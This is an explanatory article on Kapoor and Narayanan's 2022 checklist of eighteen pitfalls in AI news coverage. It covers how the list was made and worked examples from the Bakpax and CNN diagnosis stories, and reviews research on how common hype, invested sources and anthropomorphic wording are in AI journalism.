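# Kapoor and Narayanan's Eighteen Pitfalls in AI Journalism

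## Where the checklist came from and who uses it

On 30 September 2022 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published a list of eighteen errors, which they call pitfalls, that recur in news stories about artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all of them make AI look more capable, more human or more useful than the evidence shows. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) is a PDF that numbers the pitfalls and gives an example of each from a real article. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), introduces the list and criticizes three articles at length.

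ChatGPT appeared two months after the checklist. Most of the articles in the PDF date from 2019 to 2022, and several concern software with one narrow job, such as grading homework or finding disease in medical images.

### What counts as hype

Kapoor and Narayanan wanted to help readers detect hype and help journalists avoid it, but they never define the word. They seem to use it to mean a claim about AI that goes beyond the evidence given for it. In that sense, a claim can be hype and still come true. A New York Times article of February 2021 predicted that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational", and Kapoor and Narayanan used the sentence to illustrate pitfall 7 (Unjustified claims about future progress). Chatbots did become conversational, but the article had given readers no grounds for expecting it.

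In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), Savannah Thais of Columbia University defines hype more strictly, as any performance claim, story about capabilities or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For Thais, empirical support means reproducible research that is worded exactly and whose results hold outside the original experiment. It would be hype, for example, to write that a model understands language because it scored well on a multiple-choice test. By this standard, an article could accurately report a company's result and the evidence for it and still spread hype if nobody had reproduced the result.

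Some of the eighteen pitfalls are not claims and are better understood as ways that hype gets into an article, or that an article leaves an inflated impression without saying anything false. For example, pitfall 2 (Suggestive imagery) concerns pictures of humanoid robots, and pitfall 11 (Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties) concerns whom a reporter quotes.

### The authors and their newsletter

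"Snake oil" is an old American term for a worthless remedy sold with grand promises. Narayanan applied it to AI in a talk and put the slides online on 19 November 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan write in AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, and that within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. Narayanan held off because he didn't feel ready to write one.

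Kapoor, who had built predictive models at Facebook, joined the work after taking a fall 2020 course that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matt Salganik. The class examined whether everything becomes predictable given enough data. In almost every attempt to predict social outcomes that the class studied, from children's school results to geopolitical events, forecasters had run into strong limits whatever method they used. The exception was a series of recent papers on civil war, which reported that AI far outperformed older statistical methods. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in every one of these papers that claimed superior performance. Once they corrected the errors, the AI methods did no better than twenty-year-old methods. The papers had passed peer review, and other researchers had cited them hundreds of times.

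That experience may explain why Pitfall 11 groups academics who built an AI tool with company spokespeople, as people with a stake in the story. Without that background, the grouping could seem harsh.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the newsletter while working on a book, also called *AI Snake Oil*, which Princeton University Press published in September 2024. The book criticized products already in use, especially software for predicting crime or choosing whom to hire, but they said that much of AI is not snake oil. In the post announcing the book, they also promised an analysis of "how pervasive AI hype is in the media", but the checklist that followed does not measure this.

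Kapoor was a doctoral student at the time and Narayanan an associate professor. Narayanan became director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in July 2023 (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). Kapoor has since finished the doctorate and will join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor. Princeton University's *Bio* of Kapoor puts the newsletter's readership at over 90,000. The newsletter took its present name in September 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan turned from current products to the medium-term future of AI.

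### How they made the list

Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed over 50 news stories about AI from five outlets: The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They drew the eighteen pitfalls from these stories and grouped them under four headings, which cover comparisons with humans, exaggerated claims, self-interested sources and missing limitations. They do not report how they chose the articles, how many contained each pitfall, or whether two people reading the same article separately would have marked the same passages.

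The eighteen examples in the PDF come from just nine articles. A December 2019 New York Times feature about a homework-grading product named Bakpax supplies seven of them, and a CNN story about medical diagnosis supplies three. None come from TechCrunch or VentureBeat. The examples for pitfall 17 (Performance numbers reported without uncertainty estimation or caveats) and pitfall 18 (The fallacy of inscrutability) come from Bloomberg and WIRED, which are not among the five sampled outlets. A revision note shows that Kapoor and Narayanan replaced the example for pitfall 18 on the day of publication.

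None of this undermines the claim that the errors occur. Readers can check each example, and some are damning. The Times feature cited a study as evidence that machine-learning systems raise student performance above the level of conventional classes, but according to Kapoor and Narayanan, the study never mentions machine learning. Other examples are closer to matters of taste. For pitfall 10 (Deep-sounding terms for banal actions), they quote a Times writer who asks "the gods of artificial intelligence" to turn on the light, which most readers would probably take as a joke.

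The list doesn't show how common the errors are. If Kapoor and Narayanan looked for bad articles, they would have found many pitfalls however good the average article was. An estimate would need a random sample from a defined population, such as every article about AI in five newspapers over one year. The sample would also need to be large, because if a pitfall appeared in half of a random sample of 50 articles, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent.

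It would also need two or more people to mark the same articles independently, because the categories overlap. The Bakpax feature describes a platform that can "read students' handwriting and auto-grade schoolwork". Kapoor and Narayanan put the phrase under pitfall 12 (Repeating or re-using PR terms and statements) because they found the same terms on the company's website. Another reader could just as easily put it under pitfall 1 (Attributing agency to AI). In their newsletter post, Kapoor and Narayanan count 19 issues in that article and 9 in the CNN story, but two other readers might well reach different totals.

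### Earlier guides

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that much of their list draws on earlier work. They credit Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, for the idea behind pitfall 10. For pitfall 15 (Limitations addressed in a "skeptics" framing), they refer readers to Bender's reply to an April 2022 New York Times Magazine article on language models. In their view, the article presented Bender and others as skeptics without engaging with their arguments. Pitfall 15 therefore relies on one side's account of an ongoing dispute, though the complaint may be fair.

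Pitfalls 1 and 2 closely resemble ideas in an earlier project by Daniel Leufer, a philosopher and policy analyst who was a Mozilla Foundation fellow from 2019 to 2020. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, the eight misconceptions he set out to debunk include the beliefs that AI has agency and that AI means shiny humanoid robots. Leufer argues that headlines that give AI agency, such as "AI has developed a vaccine", overstate what the software does, hide the labor of the people who use it, and leave nobody answerable when something goes wrong. The project's website has a tool that rewrites such headlines to mention the people involved.

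Leufer chose the topics differently from Kapoor and Narayanan. AI Myths' *The project* describes a brainstorming session at the 2019 RightsCon conference in Tunis, followed by a survey in which people ranked the candidates and further consultation. This process identifies the misconceptions that people in the field consider worst. Kapoor and Narayanan started from published articles, so they could cite real sentences.

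Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy research center at Georgetown Law, went further than either. Tucker (2022) announced in *Artifice and Intelligence* that the center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its staff would instead describe the specific technology, state what companies keep secret about it, name the companies, and attribute agency only to the people who build and use it. Kapoor and Narayanan keep the word AI, but their pitfall 1 is attributing agency to AI, which Tucker's last rule forbids. Her rule about secrecy also resembles their advice in pitfall 18, that journalists should press AI's developers for answers instead of treating it as an unknowable black box.

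The other two guides they credit are more practical. Ben Shneiderman, who researches how people interact with computers, wrote guidelines that stress human oversight and control, and he collected headlines that neglect them. *How to report effectively on artificial intelligence* (Sivadas and Argoub, 2021) gathers advice from seven reporters and experts, including questions to ask about any AI study, such as what data the researchers used, what the error rate is, and why the algorithm fails on certain inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan's list has less of this advice and is mostly a catalogue of errors in news articles.

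### Who uses it

In 2023, Kapoor complemented the checklist with a guide for reporters, written with Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and Ari Sen, a journalist at the Dallas Morning News. *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, is meant to be used before an article exists, and most of its questions can't be answered by reading the finished article, however closely. They include what data the developers trained the model on, whether the people in the data consented, who labeled the data and for what pay, and whether anyone has tried the model outside the developer's own test data.

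The three authors also go further than pitfall 17 on accuracy figures, and want reporters to ask which kind of mistake is worse. A cancer-screening tool that raises a false alarm may send a healthy person for an unnecessary test, while one that misses a tumor may deprive a patient of early treatment. A single accuracy figure combines these two kinds of error, which can also hide unfairness. When ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, it found similar accuracy for Black and white defendants but twice as many false positives for Black defendants.

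Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of why to ask such questions early is a sepsis prediction tool that Epic, a large healthcare software company, released in 2016. Hundreds of US hospitals used it without independent validation. University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised. A year later, after a series of investigations by Stat News, Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version. A reporter writing about the tool in 2018 could have avoided superlatives and robot pictures and still repeated performance claims that nobody outside the company had checked.

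The guide describes reporters' habit of repeating what a model's producer has told them as "a common issue" in "our analysis of AI news". If that is the earlier analysis behind the checklist, no published count supports the word "common".

The University of Cambridge recommends both documents in the *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre created the toolkit after participants in its 2023 workshop on responsible AI journalism asked for one place that would gather the many existing sets of guidelines. It describes the checklist as a read of under half an hour for journalists and communicators, and lists Shneiderman's guidelines and Sivadas and Argoub's advice on the same page. The centre names Schellmann as a third author of the checklist, but the PDF lists only Kapoor and Narayanan. The most likely explanation is that the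 centre confused the checklist with the Columbia Journalism Review guide, the next item on the page.

Researchers have mostly cited the list in passing. Cai and Nishal (2023), in *Motivations, Goals, and Pathways for AI Literacy for Journalism*, call it a taxonomy of pitfalls and cite it to support their claim that hype persists in news coverage, before proposing an AI course for journalists of every specialty. (They describe all five outlets as American, though the Financial Times is British.) The list is good evidence that hype was still appearing in 2022, but it doesn't show whether coverage was getting better or worse. Thais considers it "essential" that journalists adopt the checklist along with Shneiderman's guidelines and Sivadas and Argoub's advice, but cites no test of whether doing so improves coverage.

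No published study appears to have used the eighteen items to code a large body of articles, which would be the direct way to find out how often each one occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor do not give the list much prominence. Their page of their most important essays has a section for the AI Snake Oil years, which includes a 2023 checklist on reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, but not the checklist for journalists.

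## How to check an article against the eighteen pitfalls

A reader can check for most of the pitfalls from the article alone. A few require further research, because a news story alone doesn't show whether it misreports a study or borrows a company's wording. Kapoor and Narayanan describe each error and why it misleads, but mostly leave readers to work out how to check for it.

### The list

The first four pitfalls are flawed comparisons between AI and people. Kapoor and Narayanan think these comparisons make AI, which is a broad set of tools, look like something that can act on its own.

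1. Attributing agency to AI. The software acts without human supervision, or the writer implies that it soon will.
2. Suggestive imagery. A humanoid robot illustrates a story about software, as in a CNN article on finding patterns in financial data. Readers may conclude that the AI has a body.
3. Comparison with human intelligence. The writer likens a program's learning to human learning, or its structure to the brain. This lends credence to claims that AI is sentient.
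4. Comparison with human skills. The writer ranks the tool against doctors or other workers. That suggests an equal contest, although the tool may work only in a narrow range of settings.

The next six pitfalls are exaggerated, wrong or untestable claims. They give a false sense of progress and make real advances harder to spot.

5. Hyperbole. Look for "revolutionary" or "groundbreaking" with no performance evidence nearby. Kapoor and Narayanan want extra suspicion in fields where earlier AI products failed.
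6. Uncritical comparison with historical transformations. The Financial Times quoted Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggesting that AI may matter more than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. Such comparisons are good marketing, and the reporter didn't challenge this one.
7. Unjustified claims about future progress. Underline every "will" and look for the evidence behind it.
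8. False claims about progress. The writer credits a tool with something it can't do. Product manuals and independent users are the best check.
9. Incorrect claims about what a study reports. Open the study and search it for the article's key term.
10. Deep-sounding terms for banal actions. Words like "magic" make a mundane operation sound remarkable.

Two pitfalls concern self-interested sources, who tend to make an article too optimistic when nobody else gets a say.

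11. Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties. Count the invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the product. In November 2021 the Financial Times covered Sciolink, a product for monitoring remote exams, and quoted almost nobody except its creators, despite an uproar over such software among students and even senators.
12. Repeating or re-using PR terms and statements. Paste the article's more distinctive phrases into a search engine and see whether the company used them first.

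The last six concern limitations that the writer omits or plays down.

13. No discussion of potential limitations. Common ones are bias, poor testing and harmful uses.
14. Limitations de-emphasized. Find the first serious caveat and see how far down it is.
15. Limitations addressed in a "skeptics" framing. The writer presents experts who explain a problem as people who can't see AI's potential.
16. Downplaying human labor. Ask who prepares the material, labels the data and keeps the system running. Without them in the story, the tool seems to run by itself.
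17. Performance numbers reported without uncertainty estimation or caveats. A percentage appears with no word on how anyone measured it. AI tools often do worse on data that differ only slightly from the test data.
18. The fallacy of inscrutability. The writer calls AI an unknowable black box, which lets its developers avoid questions about their choices.

### The Bakpax article

The New York Times' *The Machines Are Learning, and So Are the Students* (2019) is a good article to practice on. Craig S. Smith, a former Times correspondent, wrote about new teaching software, opening with Jennifer Turner, a New Jersey algebra teacher who used Bakpax to grade homework. Six lines in the article match pitfalls, as shown below.

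| Wording | Pitfall | Kapoor and Narayanan's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI "is starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms" | 1 (Attributing agency to AI) | It implies that the software works without human supervision |
| Real progress came only with "the machine-learning revolution" | 5 (Hyperbole) | Smith gives no evidence for it |
| "The system's auto-grader teaches itself how to score" | 8 (False claims about progress) | The software compared answers with correct ones that people had fed into it |
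| "Studies show" that these systems can outdo human tutors | 9 (Incorrect claims about what a study reports) | The cited study never mentions machine learning |
| Bakpax can "read students' handwriting" | 12 (Repeating or re-using PR terms and statements) | The company's website had the same phrase |
| Online courses "have freed teachers from lecturing" | 16 (Downplaying human labor) | People had to record the lectures and maintain the courses |

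To identify pitfalls 8, 9 and 12, Kapoor and Narayanan needed evidence from outside the article. They had to know how the grader worked, open the study and find an archived copy of the website. Smith makes the claim about tutors worse in the next sentence by writing that AI tutors do better partly because a computer is "more patient and often more insightful". This anthropomorphic language explains a result that the study did not attribute to machine learning.

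Smith relies on four people. Jose Ferreira founded Bakpax, and John Newkirk runs Acuitus, another company whose product Smith describes. Turner is a happy customer. Terrence Sejnowski heads a neurobiology laboratory and co-created a large online course. He expects education to be the "killer app" for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Nobody in the article has tested Bakpax independently or doubts that it works. Smith raises only one risk, to students' privacy, and includes the companies' assurance that they mask identities and encrypt the data. Kapoor and Narayanan count this under pitfall 13 (No discussion of potential limitations).

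Kapoor and Narayanan are too harsh when they also complain, in their AI as Normal Technology post, that the article gives no context about the many education products that have failed. Smith describes the failure of earlier tutoring software and the financial trouble at Knewton, Ferreira's previous company. But the only person who explains the trouble is Ferreira, who blames the loss of one big customer.

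A strict reader could mark more pitfalls. Newkirk likens AI in education to the Wright brothers' early flights, which fits pitfall 6 (Uncritical comparison with historical transformations). Riiid, a test-preparation company, claims that 20 hours of study can raise scores by 20 percent or more, and Smith doesn't say how the company measured this (pitfall 17). The article avoids pitfall 2 (Suggestive imagery), since its photographs show Turner and her classroom.

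### A caveat at the end

In September 2019, CNN reported that AI may diagnose disease as well as medical specialists do. The story was based on *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed research on how well deep learning reads medical images. In the 14 studies that tested software and professionals on the same sample, the software detected disease in 87 percent of cases at best, and the professionals in 86 percent.

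The reviewers went through over 20,500 articles and judged fewer than 1 percent robust enough to trust. Only four studies gave the professionals the extra clinical information they would normally have, so even the finding that AI matched doctors came from an artificial comparison. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's use of the story as an example of pitfall 4 (Comparison with human skills).

The shortage of good studies appears in the second paragraph of the Lancet's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *First systematic review and meta-analysis suggests AI may be as effective* (2019). CNN left the point to a comment near the end of its story from Franz Kiraly, a statistician at University College London. That is why Kapoor and Narayanan chose the story for pitfall 14 (Limitations de-emphasized). Kiraly's comment also appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to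 a study looking at the effectiveness of AI*. Kiraly thought the review was careful and its statements valid, but that the real story was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy". A quick way to catch this pitfall is to read an article's last few paragraphs first and ask whether they would change the headline.

CNN probably borrowed some of the wording that Kapoor and Narayanan criticize. Under pitfall 3 (Comparison with human intelligence), they quote CNN's description of deep learning as using "algorithms, big data, and computing power to emulate human intelligence". The Lancet's press release has almost the same phrase. Pitfall 12 mentions only companies' publicity, but a reader should also check press releases from journals and universities.

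### What "90% accuracy" can mean

Suppose a company advertises a screening tool for a disease as 90 percent accurate. A clinic uses it on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. The tool is right for 90 percent of the people with the disease and 90 percent of the people without it. It detects the disease in 45 of the 50 sick people and misses 5. Of the 950 healthy people, it clears 855 and wrongly flags 95.

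Of the tool's 140 alarms, 45 are right, or 32 percent, so a patient who gets an alarm is more likely to be healthy than sick. A tool that always answered "no" would be right about all 950 healthy people and score 95 percent, even though it would miss every sick person. If 500 of the 1,000 people had the disease, 90 percent of the original tool's alarms would be right. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the reader knows how common the condition is and which mistakes the tool makes.

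Kapoor and Narayanan's example for pitfall 17 is a Bloomberg article about a University of Chicago algorithm that predicts crime and "touts 90% accuracy". They object that the article doesn't help readers understand the number. The number wasn't a measure of accuracy. Bloomberg may have taken the word from the university, which also wrote "about 90% accuracy" in its press release, *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*.

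In an early version of the research, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2019) divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across. For each tile, they predicted a week ahead whether at least one violent crime or one property crime would occur on a given day. A prediction counted as a success if the crime came within a day of the predicted date. Their 90 percent is an average "area under the curve", which measures how well a model ranks cases and is 50 percent for random guessing. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen day with a crime than to a randomly chosen day without one.

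Li and colleagues also dropped every tile where crimes occurred on fewer than 5 percent of days, to save computation, so the result doesn't cover the parts of the city where crime was least frequent.

The final study, from 2022, has figures that would have been more useful to Bloomberg's readers. In Chicago, 43 percent of the alarms for property crime and 46 percent of those for violent crime were right. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, was 93 to 94 percent, even higher than the 90 percent figure. But crimes occurred in only 7 to 8 percent of cases, so a program that always predicted no crime would have been about as accurate. The model's alarms were still much better than random ones, which would have been right only 7 to 8 percent of the time.

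### Who counts as a skeptic

Pitfall 15 takes more judgment to check, because some critics of AI are skeptics, and a reporter may fairly call them that. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is Johnson and Iziev's *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (2022), a long New York Times Magazine article about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. To show that the article dismisses Emily Bender and other critics, they quote half a sentence from it: "Some skeptics argue that the software is capable only of blind mimicry".

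Kapoor and Narayanan cut the rest of the sentence, which gives the skeptics' reasoning that GPT-3 imitates the patterns of human language but can't generate ideas of its own. Steven Johnson, the article's author, later explains Bender's description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which remix sentences that people wrote. He also quotes Bender's view that the field's hardware, software and money had changed, but that no threshold toward AI had been crossed. Johnson quotes three other critics at some length and gives the opposing camp the unflattering name "true believers", so the charge that the article doesn't engage with the critics is too strong.

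Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism of the article's overall slant is better supported. Johnson lists points in favor of "emergent intelligence", tries GPT-3 on one playful task after another, and marvels at the results. When Meredith Whittaker, a founder of the watchdog group AI Now, asks why anyone needs to build these models, Johnson replies that it is hard to imagine the research stopping and moves on to how to train them well.

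Bender published a reply, telling readers in its title to resist the urge to be impressed. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Bender objects to phrases like "the elemental act of next-word prediction", from Johnson's article, because they make a routine operation sound profound (pitfall 10).

"Skeptic" also fits Bender poorly because Johnson needs the word to mean someone who doubts that AI will get very far. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) rejects the category itself, arguing that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies when it doesn't. A reader can test for pitfall 15 by deleting the label and checking whether the article still contains an argument and a serious answer to it. If it does, the label did little harm.

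### Whether AI is a black box

Pitfall 18 is the most debatable item on the list. Its example is a WIRED article titled *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*. In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, the writer argues that models have too many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for anyone to understand how they reason. Lenders therefore couldn't use them for credit scoring and still obey laws on discrimination and explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the writer ignores the field of research on interpreting models, and that the laws concern how a system treats people, which outsiders can study without seeing inside it.

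Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that "black box" is a category error comes from the computer scientist Joshua Kroll. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Kroll argues that people who use the term focus on the machinery when they should look at whoever chose to use it. An advertising company may struggle to say why one person saw one ad, but it keeps paying for the system because it has measured the clicks and the profit. Anyone who deploys a system must have had some reason to think it would work. Outsiders can ask for that reason, along with the goals, the rejected alternatives and the test results, and they can compare the system's decisions across groups of people. If the operator has no good answers, Kroll would call that malpractice rather than evidence that the system can't be understood.

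One could object that the people who build large language models say they don't understand them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn this.

Amodei and Kroll can both be right, because they mean different things by understanding. Amodei means tracing how a model's internal calculations lead to a particular answer. Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", but asks whether their owners can justify using them. A company that can't trace its chatbot's calculations can still tell a reporter how it tested the chatbot and what went wrong.

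Kroll's argument works best for a system with one job. A lender can check whether a credit model predicts repayment and treats applicants fairly. People use a general-purpose chatbot for legal questions, code, companionship and much else, so no list of requirements could be complete, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Knowing how the model works would help to predict what it will do in untested situations. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's post, asking whether "black box" might be a useful description of general-purpose language models. It is useful as long as the writer means that a model's internals are poorly understood, so Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in treating every use of the term as an error.

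A tool that nobody fully understands can still be useful. Monte Carlo simulations, for example, estimate a result from many random trials. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys's observation that physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice.

Calling software a "black box" can even put pressure on developers. Two of the scientists who commented on the diagnosis study for the Science Media Centre used the term to criticize the software. Maggie Cheang of the Institute of Cancer Research used it for how developers train and validate their algorithms, and wanted randomized trials. Dennis Wang of the University of Sheffield complained that many of the algorithms were poorly described. Developers could fix both problems, so quoting either scientist would follow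 the advice under pitfall 18.

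## Does the checklist target the right problems?

A pitfall is only worth looking for if it is common or harmful. Kapoor and Narayanan assume that hype is common in the news, that people with a stake in a product make stories about it too optimistic, and that describing software in human terms misleads readers. Other researchers have gathered evidence on all three assumptions, though without using the checklist.

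### How much hype there is

The most direct evidence comes from the year before the checklist appeared. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles for "hype rhetoric", meaning superlatives and grandiose expectations, and "disappointment rhetoric", meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier hopes. The students generally agreed well when they coded the same articles.

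Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment. Disappointment was more common than hype. It sometimes ran through a whole article, such as a Times story about the failure of IBM's plans for its Watson system, while hype usually took up only a sentence or two. Fifty-three percent of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings.

Vicsek and colleagues counted something much narrower than the eighteen pitfalls, so their result is less damaging to the checklist than it looks. Their category of hype rhetoric roughly covers pitfalls 5 (Hyperbole) and 6 (Uncritical comparison with historical transformations), and the grander cases of pitfall 7 (Unjustified claims about future progress). A reporter can misdescribe a study, copy a company's phrases or quote a meaningless accuracy figure in sober language. For example, the Bakpax article's claim that the auto-grader "teaches itself how to score"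 contains no superlative.

An article that mentions shortcomings can also contain hype. Vicsek and colleagues took examples of both from one Times article of November 2021, which included a prediction that AI would "transform all realms of human experience" and a remark that current systems could be "clunky and erratic". Their figure closest to pitfall 13 (No discussion of potential limitations) is the 18 percent of articles that described benefits but no costs.

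Vicsek and colleagues also sampled a lull in coverage. AI coverage in the three newspapers peaked in 2019, dipped, and surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. They define a hype phase as a period of prominent hype rhetoric and growing coverage, and conclude that AI wasn't in one. The articles on Bakpax and medical diagnosis, which supply most of the checklist's examples, both appeared in 2019, when hype may have been worse.

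Coverage also varied widely by newspaper. Benefits outweighed costs in 58 percent of the Journal's articles, 38 percent of the Times' and 29 percent of the Post's. Of these three, Kapoor and Narayanan sampled only the Times, and technology sites such as TechCrunch may be quite different.

A study that continued past ChatGPT's release also found less hype than critics of the press tend to expect. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, often comparing AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães still criticizes the journalists because he thinks presenting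 AI as inevitable serves the interests of big technology companies.

The checklist only partly covers claims that AI's effects are inevitable. Pitfall 7 includes implying that AI will inevitably be useful in an industry, but it less clearly covers an article saying that AI will inevitably transform society, for better or worse. In the AI as Normal Technology post, Kapoor and Narayanan treat talk of AI wiping out humanity as a problem that goes beyond individual articles, because it draws attention away from present harms such as bias.

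Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, reach the opposite conclusion, that African news media fuel AI hype. They studied 724 online articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. Technology sections carried 36 percent of the articles and business sections 19 percent. Nine percent were press releases, the clearest example of pitfall 12 (Repeating or re-using PR terms and statements).

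Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of hype. For Nkoala and colleagues, hype is a worldwide "fixation" on AI, so warnings of a jobs "bloodbath" contribute to it, and so do neutral explainers, because they drive interest in the technology. This definition seems to cover almost any article about AI. The researchers also treat the frequent use of words such as "company" and "business" as a sign of hype, although a critical investigation of Google would use both. Their percentages don't describe what a typical African reader sees, because they limited the number of articles from the countries that published the most.

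Other studies of topics and tone mostly find coverage that favors the industry. In *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025) analyzed nearly 7,000 articles published in four Chilean newspapers from 2008 to 2023. Industry topics and US technology companies were prominent, while critical issues got little but growing attention. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a 2018 study in which nearly 60 percent of British articles centered on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage.

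These findings are compatible with those of Vicsek and colleagues, because a newspaper can take its topics from the industry and report them favorably without calling anything revolutionary. Readers of the leading newspapers will therefore probably catch more problems by asking where a story's claims came from than by looking for superlatives.

### Invested sources

Pitfall 11 (Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties) has better support. Vicsek and colleagues sorted the articles they studied by whether the articles quoted sources with a stake in the AI. They counted university researchers working on that AI among these sources, much as pitfall 11 does.

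| People quoted | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but they don't prove that the sources caused the tone, because the subject of a story could explain both. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company and describe what the product is for, while one covering a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition will call the victim's lawyer. A reporter who already likes a product may also see no need for a second opinion. Some of the 41 articles without an invested source quoted nobody, and an opinion column that quotes nobody may be critical for reasons unrelated to sourcing.

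Among articles that quoted only sources with a stake in AI, 38 percent of those in the Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7 percent of those in the Journal. The journalists who wrote these critical articles had added their own objections.

Where the hype appears in an article is better evidence that sources matter. Vicsek and colleagues closely read the articles with hype rhetoric and found that it often came in one or two sentences connected to industry figures with a stake in the product. These people probably supplied the exaggeration, even if something else explains the tone of the rest of the article.

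If everyone quoted in an article has a stake in the product, the article will probably be favorable, and a reader can look for independent evidence without knowing what caused the tone. But some products work, so a favorable article may be accurate, and Vicsek and colleagues didn't check the articles' claims against the facts. A journalist needs to know about causes to judge whether calling an outside expert would improve the story. A better test would compare articles about the same product in the same newspaper, with and without such an expert.

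Industry sources still dominated after ChatGPT's release, at least in the Times. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of its articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The Times tended to call industry insiders experts and present outsiders as skeptics or contrarians, which resembles pitfall 15 (Limitations addressed in a "skeptics" framing). The 67 percent does not measure pitfall 11, however, because someone who works for a technology company may be talking about a rival's product.

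### Human terms for software

Pitfalls 1 (Attributing agency to AI) and 3 (Comparison with human intelligence) depend on a claim about what readers will believe. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, that anthropomorphic language "helps produce the very misperceptions on which hype depends". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes people's views.

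They took excerpts from three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, which companies use to suggest films or products, and edited each set into two versions with the same content. One version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read one of these texts and the other 97 read openly alarming articles about AI's dangers.

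The questions produced thirteen outcomes, covering who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how far opinions moved in the two groups. A Bayes factor is a ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data, so a factor of 5 in favor of "no difference" means the results were five times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

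With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no difference on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will become as good as human teachers. The evidence for no difference was weaker for language models alone, which matters because so much AI news is now about chatbots. It favored no difference on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers.

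Hou and colleagues included the alarming articles to check whether an hour of reading could change people's minds about AI. People who read them came to view AI's effect on society much less favorably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and compared these participants only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change they found may have come from the questions. The comparison between the two wordings doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions.

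The experiment has other limits, most of which Hou and colleagues acknowledge. It lasted one session, while people read about AI for years. The participants were English speakers in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose users are not typical in age or education. The sample may also have been too small to detect a slight effect, which could still matter across a whole population.

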